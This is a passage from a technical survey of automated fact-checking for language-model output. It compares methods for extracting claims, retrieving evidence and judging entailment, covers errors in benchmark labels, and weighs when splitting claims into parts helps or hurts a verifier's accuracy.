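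In these tests, GPT-4o both extracted the claims and scored them, and the researchers who designed Claimify also designed the measures. But they checked samples by hand and agreed with the model on entailment for 75 of 80 claims.

None of the three tests penalises repetition. When Wanner and colleagues applied an existing filter for duplicates and uninformative claims to one set of biographies, the average fell from 43.5 claims to 24.0. Huang measures repetition by grouping claims whenever one entails the other. If P(C) is the share of claims in group C, the score is

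−Σ P(C) log P(C)

The variety score is zero when all the claims fall into one group, and about 0.69 for two distinct claims. It can't be used alone, because a list of unrelated, made-up claims would score very well. Huang pairs it with "correctness", the share of claims that the source entails, and "completeness", a model's estimate of the probability that the claims taken together entail the source. Completeness should catch the split sentence about Marie Curie, since the two halves don't entail the original. An extractor that returns its input unchanged gets full marks for correctness and completeness but zero for variety.

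### Training an extractor and repairing its output

Claimify relies on prompts alone. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* instead trains a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to do the whole extraction in one call. Before splitting a sentence, the model lists the relations that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time, negation and who said what.

Training has two stages. The small model first learns from about 13,700 examples by a much larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters. It then practises on about 2,300 passages that carry factuality labels. For each one it produces several sets of claims, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score is the sum of three rewards, for correct formatting, for claims that meet a quality checklist, and for claims that lead the verifier to the right verdict. The last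 of these is

1 − (p − l)²

where p is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that the claims are supported, and l is 1 if the passage is really supported and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a passage contains one error, so l is 0. If the extractor isolates the error, the verifier might give three claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is 0.43 and the reward is 0.81. If the extractor loses the error and all three claims get 0.9, the reward is only 0.19.

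The researchers tested the result in six settings, four using biographies and two using answers on broader subjects. Macro-F1 here gives equal weight to the "supported" and "not supported" verdicts.

| Extractor | Average macro-F1 | Claims per input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B model | 71.75% | 8.1 |
| Same 8B model and prompt, untrained | 69.17% | 7.8 |
| 405B model, same prompt | 71.07% | 8.7 |
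| 8B model, *VERISCORE* prompt | 69.76% | 8.3 |
| 8B model, FActScore prompt | 65.51% | 22.9 |

Training therefore made the small model perform as well as one fifty times its size. But it helped only on biographies, the kind of text used in the second stage of training. Macro-F1 rose in all four biography settings and fell slightly in the other two, from 68.6% to 67.2% and from 60.0% to 59.2%. When the researchers skipped the first stage and left out the checklist, so that the model learned mainly to satisfy the verifier, it made larger claims and the first of those two scores fell further, to 64.9%. An extractor can evidently adapt to one verifier and one kind of text in ways that don't transfer to others.

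Huang trained even smaller models, with 80 to 780 million parameters, using the three measures from *DecMetrics* as rewards. The largest scored 99.0% for correctness, compared with 94.8% for a general model with 32 billion parameters. The test was easy, though, because inputs averaged only 1.5 reference claims. Training with the rewards also raised correctness only from 98.9% to 99.0% and did not change completeness.

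Another approach is to repair the extractor's output without changing the extractor. *CREDENCE* checks the extracted claims for multiple clauses, names or numbers lost in extraction, and near-duplicates. Fixed rules split, complete or delete the faulty claims, and if that isn't enough, the model gets one more try. In the paper's example, a sentence about Albert Einstein yields the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and the repair step restores his name.

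The paper's abstract reports that rule-based repair cut the rate of compound claims by 47% to 100%. The large reductions come from a benchmark that its authors acknowledge building with the same logic as the repair rules. On 1,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had split, the rules changed almost nothing. For one model, Qwen3-8B, 6.6% of claims were compound both before and after repair, and adding the second try reduced this to 5.3%.

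The second try can also make the output worse, and in about 4% of cases on the paper's own benchmark, it increased the share of compound claims. One output correctly separated the number of volunteers in a vaccine trial from the vaccine's effect on symptoms. When asked to repair it, the model joined them again as "The vaccine, which was tested on 3,200 volunteers, reduced symptoms by 35%". The checks also don't test for meaning. The two claims about the database and the website pass for both atomicity and preserved details, since the time appears in one of them and no check looks for the word "because".

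### The missing scope of a claim

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, argue that replacing pronouns and completing names is only part of making a claim checkable. Professional fact-checkers write a claim in checkable form before they look for evidence, which also requires settling which period, population and measure the claim is about, and which release of the data to use.

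Their example is "unemployment is falling". If the rate was 4.0% in January, 4.5% in June and 4.4% in July, unemployment has fallen since June but risen since January. It may have fallen among adults as a whole but risen among people under 25, or fallen in a survey while the number of people claiming benefits went up. If the statistics agency later revises July's figure to 4.5%, the fall since June disappears. The sentence has no pronoun to replace and no unfamiliar name to explain, so an extractor could pass it on unchanged.

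Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge the same gap. Claimify can flag "next year" as ambiguous, but it may not flag "The unemployment rate decreased in California", because no phrase in that sentence has two meanings. They would like every claim to include a time, but many texts don't give one, and rejecting all such sentences would leave much less to check. A checker could instead choose the most likely period and mark it as an assumption, as Claimify already does in brackets for other inferred context. The choice could still be wrong, but readers could see it and disagree.

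Kekatos and colleagues also looked for a criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. They found none in the 121 works they reviewed, which run to the end of August 2026, though they don't claim that none exists elsewhere. An obvious candidate is entailment in both directions, where the source entails every claim and the claims together entail the source. Huang's correctness and completeness scores estimate roughly this, with a model as the judge. Two-way entailment would rule out the split sentence about Marie Curie and the lost "because", but it wouldn't help with scope. "Unemployment is falling", extracted word for word, entails its source and follows from it, but a checker still can't give it a verdict without choosing a time period.

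## Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

Even a clear claim must be checked against evidence. The choice of evidence can decide the verdict, since one source may support a claim that another doesn't mention.

### Sources of evidence

The simplest source of evidence is a supplied document, such as the article a model had to summarise. The checker doesn't have to search for anything, so a failed search can't cause a wrong verdict. But this tests only whether a claim is faithful to the document, not whether it is true.

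A fixed corpus, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia, covers more and stays the same, so other people can repeat the check. The more of it the checker reads, the more claims it can settle. FActScore compares a biography with a single Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* fails because Flaherty's page doesn't support it, although the film's page does.

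Open web search can find evidence on recent events and obscure subjects, but its results change over time and include unreliable pages. It may also return an existing fact-check of the same claim, which makes a checker look better on old claims than it would be on new ones. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this problem for most misinformation claims in one dataset of web evidence.

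For well-documented subjects, searching the whole web may add little to searching Wikipedia. *FactAlign* (2024) reports replacing Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE, the checker described below. The numbers of supported and unsupported claims correlated with those from the original version at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. Correlated totals don't guarantee the same verdicts on individual claims, though.

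A checker can also test claims without outside evidence by asking the model the same question several times, a method called self-consistency. For example, ChatGPT gave different birth dates for Mark Bils, which was a good reason to doubt all of them, since at most one could be right. Agreement between answers is weaker evidence that they are correct, because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time. Self-consistency can therefore help a checker choose which claims to look up, but it can't show that a claim is true.

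### SAFE, from claim to verdict

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), first splits an answer into atomic facts, such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford". A language model rewrites this claim to name the film, then checks whether it is relevant to the user's question and drops it if it isn't.

For each remaining claim, the model writes a Google query and collects the snippets, the short extracts that Google shows with its results. It repeats this step five times by default. It then compares the claim with the snippets and labels it supported or not supported.

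Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE with human judgements on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access checked each claim, and the majority decided the label. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of claims and FActScore on 70.0%. But SAFE took nearly 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer.

The same study introduced a simpler checker, BAFE, which checks one Wikipedia page and runs a single Google query only if that page doesn't support the claim. It agreed with the human majority on 89.3% of claims, in about seven minutes and for about 7 cents per answer. SAFE's extra queries evidently didn't improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that many returned duplicates, and they suspect the additional text distracted the model.

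### Making search-based checking cheaper

*VERISCORE*'s method needs fewer steps than SAFE but is still slow. A typical answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and requires about 60 model calls and searches, which take around 100 seconds. *VeriFastScore* replaces the separate extraction and judging calls with a single call. It searches Google for each sentence of the answer as written and pools the snippets, about 186 per answer. An 8-billion-parameter model then takes the answer and the snippets and outputs the claims with their verdicts.

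The small model is 6.6 times faster overall, and its scores correlate with *VERISCORE*'s at 0.80. GPT-4o, given the same task and three worked examples, reached only 0.33. However, the small model learned from *VERISCORE*'s verdicts, so this correlation measures how well it imitates *VERISCORE*, including its mistakes. It matches *VERISCORE* less closely on individual claims, giving the same verdict on 66% of *VERISCORE*'s claims and a different one on about 18%, and missing 15%.

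Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, found faults in 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one answer. Many were repetitions, and SAFE's relevance check had also removed the definition of a priori knowledge from an answer on that subject. Wan and Tan's checker extracts claims from long stretches of text, up to the whole answer. In the same call, the model labels each claim from memory. If the label is definite and the model assigns it a high enough probability, the checker accepts it without a search.

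For the remaining claims, FaStfact downloads whole web pages and selects the most relevant passages. The pages average about 7,000 words, compared with 24 for a snippet. Even so, FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, while *VERISCORE*'s method used 22,800 and SAFE used 49,600.

Skipping the search has the same weakness as self-consistency, since a confident misconception can pass the check. Wan and colleagues report an average factuality score of 0.780, close to the 0.792 they calculated from human annotations. But this average hides errors in opposite directions. Compared with the human annotations, the checker scored biographies too high (0.677 against 0.522) and a set of open-ended answers too low (0.774 against 0.889).

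*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared these checkers with its own, which judges simple sentences whole and examines complex ones in parts. The table gives the results. Every checker used GPT-4o-mini except VeriFastScore, which uses its own trained model. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so always giving the same verdict scores 50%. The search counts come from one of the three benchmarks, and the other columns are averages over all three.

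| Checker | Searches per answer | Sentences given a verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| *VERISCORE* | 33.6 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| *VeriFastScore* | 19.6 | 87.9% | 58.4% |
| FaStfact | 4.7 (page downloads) | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 21.3 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

SAFE performs barely better than chance. The scoring puts it at a disadvantage, because one failed claim fails the whole sentence and SAFE extracts far more claims than the other systems. FaStfact's low coverage depends heavily on the model used. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it gave verdicts on 86% of sentences.

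In a simplified version of ElementCheck, passages from five full pages gave a balanced accuracy of 51.1%, compared with 55.3% for ten snippets. Adding a new search on whatever the first one had left unsettled raised the snippet version's balanced accuracy to 70.5%. Before that change, the checker's ordinary accuracy was 79%, but it caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences. Afterwards it caught 52%.

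*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) also makes further searches conditional. After each search, the model gives a verdict if it is confident enough and otherwise writes another query. The researchers report that this cut model costs by an average factor of 7.6 and search costs by an average factor of 16.5, while performing slightly better than the other systems they tested.

### How a verifier judges entailment

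Once the checker has its evidence, the verifier judges whether it entails the claim. A large general model can do this from written instructions, but the many comparisons make it expensive. Checking the 26 to 41 facts in a short biography against five documents each takes 130 to 205 separate judgements.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a model with 770 million parameters that does nothing else. It reads one document D and one claim c and returns a score M(D, c) between 0 and 1. If there are several documents, it scores each separately, and the claim counts as supported if

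max over j of M(D<sub>j</sub>, c) > 0.5

A claim therefore passes if one document supports it, no matter how many others contradict it. A claim that is supported only by two documents combined will fail unless the checker first joins them into one text.

Checking a claim against even a single document can be difficult. According to one summary of an interview, airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview says, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines". He disagrees only about labor, so the interview doesn't support the summary. To catch this, the verifier has to notice that the summary implies experts disagree about both, and has to combine several remarks from the interview.

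MiniCheck learned to do this partly from artificial examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together. For "The bridge is older than the tower", one sentence could give the bridge's date and the other the tower's. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and others that each left one out. The documents are nearly alike, but only the complete one supports the claim, so MiniCheck has to learn to look for the missing detail.

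The training set combined about 14,000 artificial examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The paper reports that the small model matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten datasets at 1/400 of the cost.

Small and large verifiers can also share the work. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a system that passes a claim immediately if a small entailment model is more than 99% confident that the evidence supports it. A large model judges the rest. This saves money on easy claims, but if the small model is confident and wrong, the unsupported claim passes without another check.

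### "Refuted" and "not enough evidence"

MiniCheck has only two labels, supported and unsupported. It merges "refuted" and "not enough evidence" into the second label on the grounds that contradictions are rare in its benchmark. Two labels are enough for counting supported claims, but not for correcting an answer. The writer should change a date that the evidence refutes, but if the search found nothing, the date may be right, and the writer should look further or mark it as unconfirmed.

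Separate labels also make it easier to find out what went wrong, such as whether a claim was false or the search failed. FaStfact distinguishes "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence", and uses "unverifiable" for opinions and ambiguous claims that extraction should have removed.

A verdict of "not enough evidence" can be wrong because the search missed the evidence or because the verifier misused it. Pavlíček and colleagues separated these two causes by testing a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims. About two thirds came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which use claims written for testing against Wikipedia, and the rest were real-world claims from AVeriTeC.

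The checker was first given small collections of passages chosen from the annotators' evidence, so that finding the right one was easy. It still answered "not enough evidence" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. For 33 of these, the model had the complete evidence. It did not reach a verdict in 15 of these cases, and in the other 18 an automatic rule overturned its verdict.

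One of the overturned verdicts concerned the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model read a passage that refuted this and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule requires every "supported" verdict to have a supporting passage, and there was none, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough evidence". Such rules are meant to make a checker cautious, but on AVeriTeC they lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%, which is slightly below the 66% that answering "refuted" every time would have scored.

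When the same checker had to search all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, large archives of web pages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that replacing the evidence systems had found with evidence annotators had chosen raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. So checkers often misjudge claims even when they have good evidence, and they make many more errors when they have to find it in a realistic search.

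Letting the model plan extra searches didn't recover the loss in Pavlíček and colleagues' study, though with about 100 claims per dataset they could have missed a modest gain. This seems to conflict with ElementCheck, where a second search helped. The type of claim may explain the difference, since sentences from long answers often have several parts, and a search on the whole sentence can miss one.

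Poor evidence can make verdicts less accurate than no evidence at all. Usmanova and colleagues tested systems on ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media claims about the climate with scientific abstracts. Adding search results lowered the accuracy of large language models, and small trained models given only the claim performed best. This also casts doubt on the dataset, because a model can do well without evidence only if the wording of the claims helps to reveal the label.

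Verdicts aren't fully repeatable either. Pavlíček and colleagues sent their model the same 293 requests twice, with settings meant to remove randomness, and 20 verdicts changed. They therefore don't treat differences of up to four points between methods as evidence that one is better.

### When specialists disagree with a checker

All these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels are right for research reports written by AI agents that search the literature. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed six research questions in their own field, received a report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

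A quarter of the claims the specialists checked were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by altering a sentence from a report to introduce an error, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The others were narrow claims that the cited source confirmed. Without AI assistance, the specialists labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

About four in five hidden claims were wrong by design, so labeling every claim "unsupported" would have scored around 80%. The specialists' score of 60.8% means they missed at least roughly a quarter of the planted errors, in reports on subjects they knew well. Because errors were so common in the test, the score doesn't estimate how well specialists would do on an ordinary report.

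Huang and colleagues propose keeping benchmark labels open to challenge through a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. Each claim has a label and a written reason. When a new verifier's verdict differs from the label, the verifier must submit that verdict with evidence. An auditor compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the verifier's argument is stronger. The verifier is then scored against the revised labels.

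When the specialists acted as auditors, with a stronger AI verifier in each round, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. They corrected their own mistake after seeing a correct verdict on 22.4% of hidden claims, kept a correct answer despite a wrong verdict on 13.3%, and abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong verdict on 2.8%. This shows that they didn't simply defer to the AI. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again.

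The procedure takes more expert time at the start than later on. Building the benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours, and the initial labeling accounted for about two thirds of the expert effort on the test claims.

The study's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context and searches for relevant documents. It summarises each one, asks follow-up questions about details the summary left out, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient. Using GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of 621 test claims correctly, compared with 58.5% for FIRE, 55.9% for SAFE and 52.5% for *VERISCORE*'s method. With GPT-5, it reached 87.2%.

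SAFE labelled only 41% of the supported claims as supported. Support for a research claim is often spread across a paper, and checkers that read only snippets tend to label a claim "unsupported" when they find no direct match. Anyone who took that label to mean "false" would have rejected most of the true claims.

DeepFact-Eval's thorough checking cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. The comparison also favours DeepFact-Eval, because it was the challenger in two of the three audit rounds and its successful arguments are now part of the labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that updating a benchmark can tune it to the verifiers involved. I doubt this explains the whole 27-point lead over SAFE, since DeepFact-Eval also agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an older benchmark of scientific claims, and 82.0% of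 those in Factcheck-Bench.

The researchers re-examined the claims on which the verifier and the label disagreed on those two benchmarks, and raised their estimates of the verifier's accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. This review could only raise the estimates, because it excluded claims on which the verifier and the label agreed but might both be wrong.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models judged each example. If any of them disagreed with the human label, a model was given separate prompts to assess whether the disagreeing model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 examples for people to inspect. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the full set) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the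 models were wrong.

In one ambiguous example, deciding whether the document supports the claim requires knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" are both names for Manchester United. A model made the connection, but an annotator who doesn't follow football might not. Other examples depended on how to treat rounding, such as whether a document that gives 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate set, GRAYFACTS, leaving a cleaner benchmark, CLEARFACTS. This changed how the verifiers ranked. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck ranked second of nine models on the original labels but fifth on CLEARFACTS, behind several larger models. The two strongest models gave the same verdict on only 69% of GRAYFACTS examples, compared with 85% on CLEARFACTS.

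Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had first filtered out many unverifiable claims and balanced the labels. Their search also couldn't find a wrong label that all four models agreed with. Still, a difference of two or three points between verifiers means little if several percent of the labels are wrong.

### Which claims are hardest to judge

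When a claim needs several pieces of evidence, it is difficult to find them and to judge the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate the search problem with the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". One passage names the founder as Mira, another gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. The third passage shares only the country with the claim, so a search on the claim may miss it. A checker may need to get the name Alder from the second passage before it can search for the third.

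Seo and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck judged scientific claims nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, with macro-F1 scores of 89.8% and 93.2%. The gap was wider on HoVer, whose claims require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles (74.9% and 85.3%), and on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data (59.3% and 75.1%). Adding artificial multi-step examples to a similar small model's training data raised its score from 75.6% to 81.0% on HoVer and from 58.5% to 66.0% on CoverBench. These models are old now, but the results show that a verifier can have a good average score and still do poorly on complex claims.

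Evidence can also be out of date. A search for the price of a prescription or the holder of an office can return pages from several years, each correct when it was written. If a chatbot repeats an old page and the checker reads the same one, the outdated claim will pass. A saved copy of Wikipedia can't be used to verify anything that happened after its date, and it may lead the checker to reject a true claim about a recent change. The checker needs a date in the claim and a date for each piece of evidence.

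A checker may find too little evidence for claims in local news. Wan and colleagues note that their checker performs worse when information is scarce, behind a paywall or buried in less reputable sources, and all of these can apply to a council vote or a school closure. If the only report is in a newspaper that the checker can't open, the right verdict is "not enough evidence". Systems are particularly bad at recognising when this verdict applies. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition between fact-checking systems, none scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

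## When splitting claims into smaller ones helps and when it hurts

Splitting a claim gives the verifier more chances to find an error, but also more chances to make one. The calculation below compares these effects using invented rates, and assumes that the verifier's mistakes on different parts are independent.

Suppose a claim has five parts, all true, and the checker accepts it only if every part passes. If the verifier wrongly rejects a true part 5% of the time, all five pass with probability 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77.4%. The checker therefore rejects 22.6% of true five-part claims.

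The same strictness helps when one of the parts is false. Suppose the verifier catches a false part 80% of the time. The checker accepts the claim only if the verifier misses the false part and accepts all four true ones, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 16.3%. The checker therefore rejects 83.7% of these claims. The 3.7 points above 80% come from cases where the verifier missed the false part but rejected a true one. In those cases, the checker is right to reject the claim but directs the reader to the wrong part.

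In general, if a claim has n parts, the verifier wrongly rejects a true part with probability a, and it catches a false part with probability d, then

P(reject a true claim) = 1 − (1 − a)<sup>n</sup>

P(reject a claim with one false part) = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − a)<sup>n−1</sup>

Whether splitting helps depends on how well the verifier judges the whole claim. The table compares splitting with two hypothetical whole-claim verifiers that both accept 95% of true claims but catch different numbers of errors.

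| Method | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into five parts | 77.4% | 83.7% | 80.5% |
| Whole, weaker verifier | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Whole, stronger verifier | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

Splitting scores three points higher than the weaker whole-claim verifier and seven points lower than the stronger one. It would match a whole-claim verifier that catches about 66% of errors. If the rate of wrong rejections drops from 5% to 1% per part, splitting scores 87.9%, about the same as the stronger verifier.

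Real mistakes are not independent. If the search misses the one document that covers a claim, all five parts may fail together. When mistakes cluster in this way, the checker rejects fewer true claims than the formula predicts.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. According to *CREDENCE*, a verifier that checks a whole claim can miss an error because strong evidence for two of three parts can outweigh the contradiction of the third. Splitting isolates the false part, but this helps only if one refuted part is enough to reject the claim. The paper describes its rule this way in one place, but as a majority vote in another. A majority vote would accept a claim with two supported parts and one refuted part, so it would miss the same error.

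### Why the experiments disagree

*MiniCheck* tested splitting on its collection of ten datasets, where each claim comes with a document. In nine of them, it split claims into atomic facts, usually two to four, and accepted a claim only if the document supported all of them. The tenth already consisted of atomic facts. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%. Among seven smaller verifiers, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2, and the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4. Splitting also multiplied the time and cost by two to four.

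These are 2024 models, but splitting hasn't produced a clearer gain with newer ones. *TriQua* reports tests on CLEARFACTS, the benchmark from which Seo and colleagues removed bad labels. With the largest of three Qwen3.5 models as verifier, judging each claim whole gave a macro-F1 of 86.2%. Splitting claims into plain triples gave 81.1%, *VERISCORE*'s method gave 83.6%, and TriQua's own method, which attaches qualifiers to triples, gave 85.9%. Judging claims whole also beat all three splitting methods with each of the other four verifiers.

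The next table compares whole-claim judging with TriQua's method, the best of the three overall.

| Verifier | Macro-F1, whole | Macro-F1, split | Supported claims accepted, whole | Supported claims accepted, split | Unsupported claims rejected, whole | Unsupported claims rejected, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.2% | 85.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.6% | 83.5% | 80.8% | 73.4% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
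| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.2% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 71.7% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| GLM-5 | 83.7% | 81.9% | 72.9% | 70.9% | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2% | 82.3% | 80.4% | 72.7% | 93.8% | 94.7% |

This is roughly what the arithmetic predicts for a strong verifier. When the models judged claims whole, they already rejected 94% to 98% of the unsupported ones, so splitting could catch few more. Four of the five models accepted fewer supported claims after splitting. The exception, Qwen3.5-397B, was also the model that splitting hurt least.

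The gap may be smaller than it looks. The researchers examined 50 claims that the benchmark labels supported and that the 122-billion-parameter model accepted whole but rejected after splitting. They judged 23 of the claims to be flawed, for example because a modifier went beyond the evidence, so nearly half of these rejections may have been correct. In another 20 cases the verifier was too strict, and splitting itself distorted the claim in only four. The sample included only cases where the benchmark's label counted against splitting, so it couldn't reveal label errors in splitting's favor.

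Both tests give the checker the evidence, and this setup favours judging claims whole. In practice a checker has to search for evidence, and a separate query for each part may find evidence that a query for the whole claim misses. The MiniCheck paper acknowledges that splitting may still be necessary for retrieval, and the TriQua paper leaves the question open.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) examines why splitting claims improves fact-checking in some studies and worsens it in others. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025), it found that weaker verifiers benefit more because smaller claims are simpler to judge. The TriQua paper cites it as also finding that splitting can hurt strong verifiers on short claims, because extraction errors carry through to the verdict. This fits the arithmetic, but a weak verifier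 won't necessarily benefit. In the MiniCheck tests, the two verifiers that lost most from splitting, SummaC-CV and QAFactEval, were among the less accurate ones. A weak verifier may also reject more of a claim's true parts.

Results on numerical claims conflict too. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of such claims, reports that splitting improved macro-F1 by 31.6% on claims that compare quantities. To check that one country's debt grew faster than another's, for instance, a verifier needs figures for both countries. The benchmark's error analysis also includes two wrong verdicts caused by splitting mistakes. The splitter broke one claim into too many pieces and failed to split another that needed it.

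*Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes/no questions lowered performance when combined with test-time scaling, in which a model produces several lines of reasoning and a selection step picks the best. Some of the questions were about side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards them. The questions also added little, because the separate lines of reasoning already covered different aspects of the claim. A model that reasons at length may already do much of the splitting itself.

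### Matching evidence to each part

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether the conflicting results depend on the evidence the verifier is given for each part of a claim. They split 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during five breaking news events into 1,169 smaller ones. The evidence was news articles published within two days of each event. Annotators labelled each smaller claim true, false or unverified and marked the fewest sentences needed to justify the label.

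The researchers then left out original claims labelled unverified and had the verifier, Qwen3-14B, judge whether the rest were true or false. Given the whole claim and all its evidence, it reached an F1 of 0.564. In the other settings, it also received the list of parts, each followed by either all the evidence again or only the sentences marked for that part. The researchers also varied whether each part came with a label, and whether that label came from the annotators or from the model's own earlier attempt.

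| Labels for the parts | All evidence repeated | Evidence matched to each part |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| No labels | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |

F1 rose from 0.564 to 0.627 with correct labels and matched evidence. Repeating all the evidence with correct labels raised it to 0.587, an improvement that could be due to chance.

But correct labels reveal much of the answer, because a verifier given one part labeled false needs little evidence to conclude that the whole claim is false. A working checker doesn't have these labels, since it has to produce them. The rise to 0.627 therefore reflects both the matched evidence and the known verdict on each part.

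The second row of the table separates these effects. Without labels, matched evidence scored 0.549, lower than both repeating all the evidence and not splitting the claims. Its balanced accuracy was slightly higher than that of the unsplit claims, at 0.622 compared with 0.607, so matched evidence alone did not clearly help. One possible reason is that the annotators chose the fewest sentences needed for each part, and the verifier may have needed the surrounding text to judge how the parts fit together.

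The third row, which uses predicted labels, is the closest to real use, although people still chose the matched evidence. Matching gave 0.596, while repeating all the evidence gave only 0.434, well below the unsplit result. The predicted labels were poor, with a macro-F1 of 56.9% on the individual parts, and the verifier evidently relied on them more when the evidence was not matched.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that the kind of labelling error matters. A second predictor, a graph neural network, was less accurate than Qwen on the parts but labelled them "unverified" more often (35% of the time, compared with 16%). With matched evidence, its labels led to nearly the same result, 0.584. They conclude that abstaining does less damage than a confident mistake. This is plausible, but the network's results had a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs, and it identified only 4% of the false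 parts.

Two other datasets had neither labels nor matched evidence for the parts, so the researchers could only list the parts and repeat the evidence. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, a collection covering many subjects, this lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims about COVID-19, F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which wasn't a significant difference. Many simple checkers similarly run one search and compare every part with the same results.

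### Learning how far to split

If verifiers differ in how well they handle long claims, a checker could adjust the size of its claims to suit the verifier. Lu and colleagues measure size by "atomicity", defined as

atomicity = log<sub>2</sub>(number of pieces of information)

A claim with one piece of information has an atomicity of 0, a claim with two has 1 and a claim with four has 2. The researchers took the atomic facts that annotators had written for FActScore and repeatedly merged them in pairs to make larger claims with up to 16 pieces each. They also split some facts into near-trivial claims such as "String exists" and gave these an atomicity of −1.

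They then measured how confident several verifiers were at each claim size, defining confidence as |P(true) − P(false)|, the gap between the probabilities that a verifier assigns to its two possible verdicts. When the verifiers had retrieved passages to read, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was most confident about single facts, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model about claims containing two facts, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on FActScore's data about claims containing four. So a small verifier isn't necessarily most confident about small claims, perhaps because its training affects what it can handle.

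Lu and colleagues trained a small network to choose how finely to split claims. The network either leaves a claim whole or has a language model split it in two, then does the same with each piece until it leaves every piece whole. Its reward for each split is the average confidence on the new claims minus the confidence on the old one. The reward uses confidence because the new claims have no true-or-false labels. Confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy across the researchers' tests.

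The paper's abstract reports that this method raised accuracy by 0.12 on average across datasets. In the detailed results, that gain applies to claims from Perplexity, an AI search engine, that contain two or four facts. On claims from ChatGPT, accuracy didn't improve overall, and it fell sharply on those with four facts, where the learned method scored 0.652 with retrieved passages and the four fixed splitting methods scored between 0.809 and 0.887. The verifier's confidence still rose because the network had learned to produce claims that the verifier was sure about, even though the verifier was often wrong.

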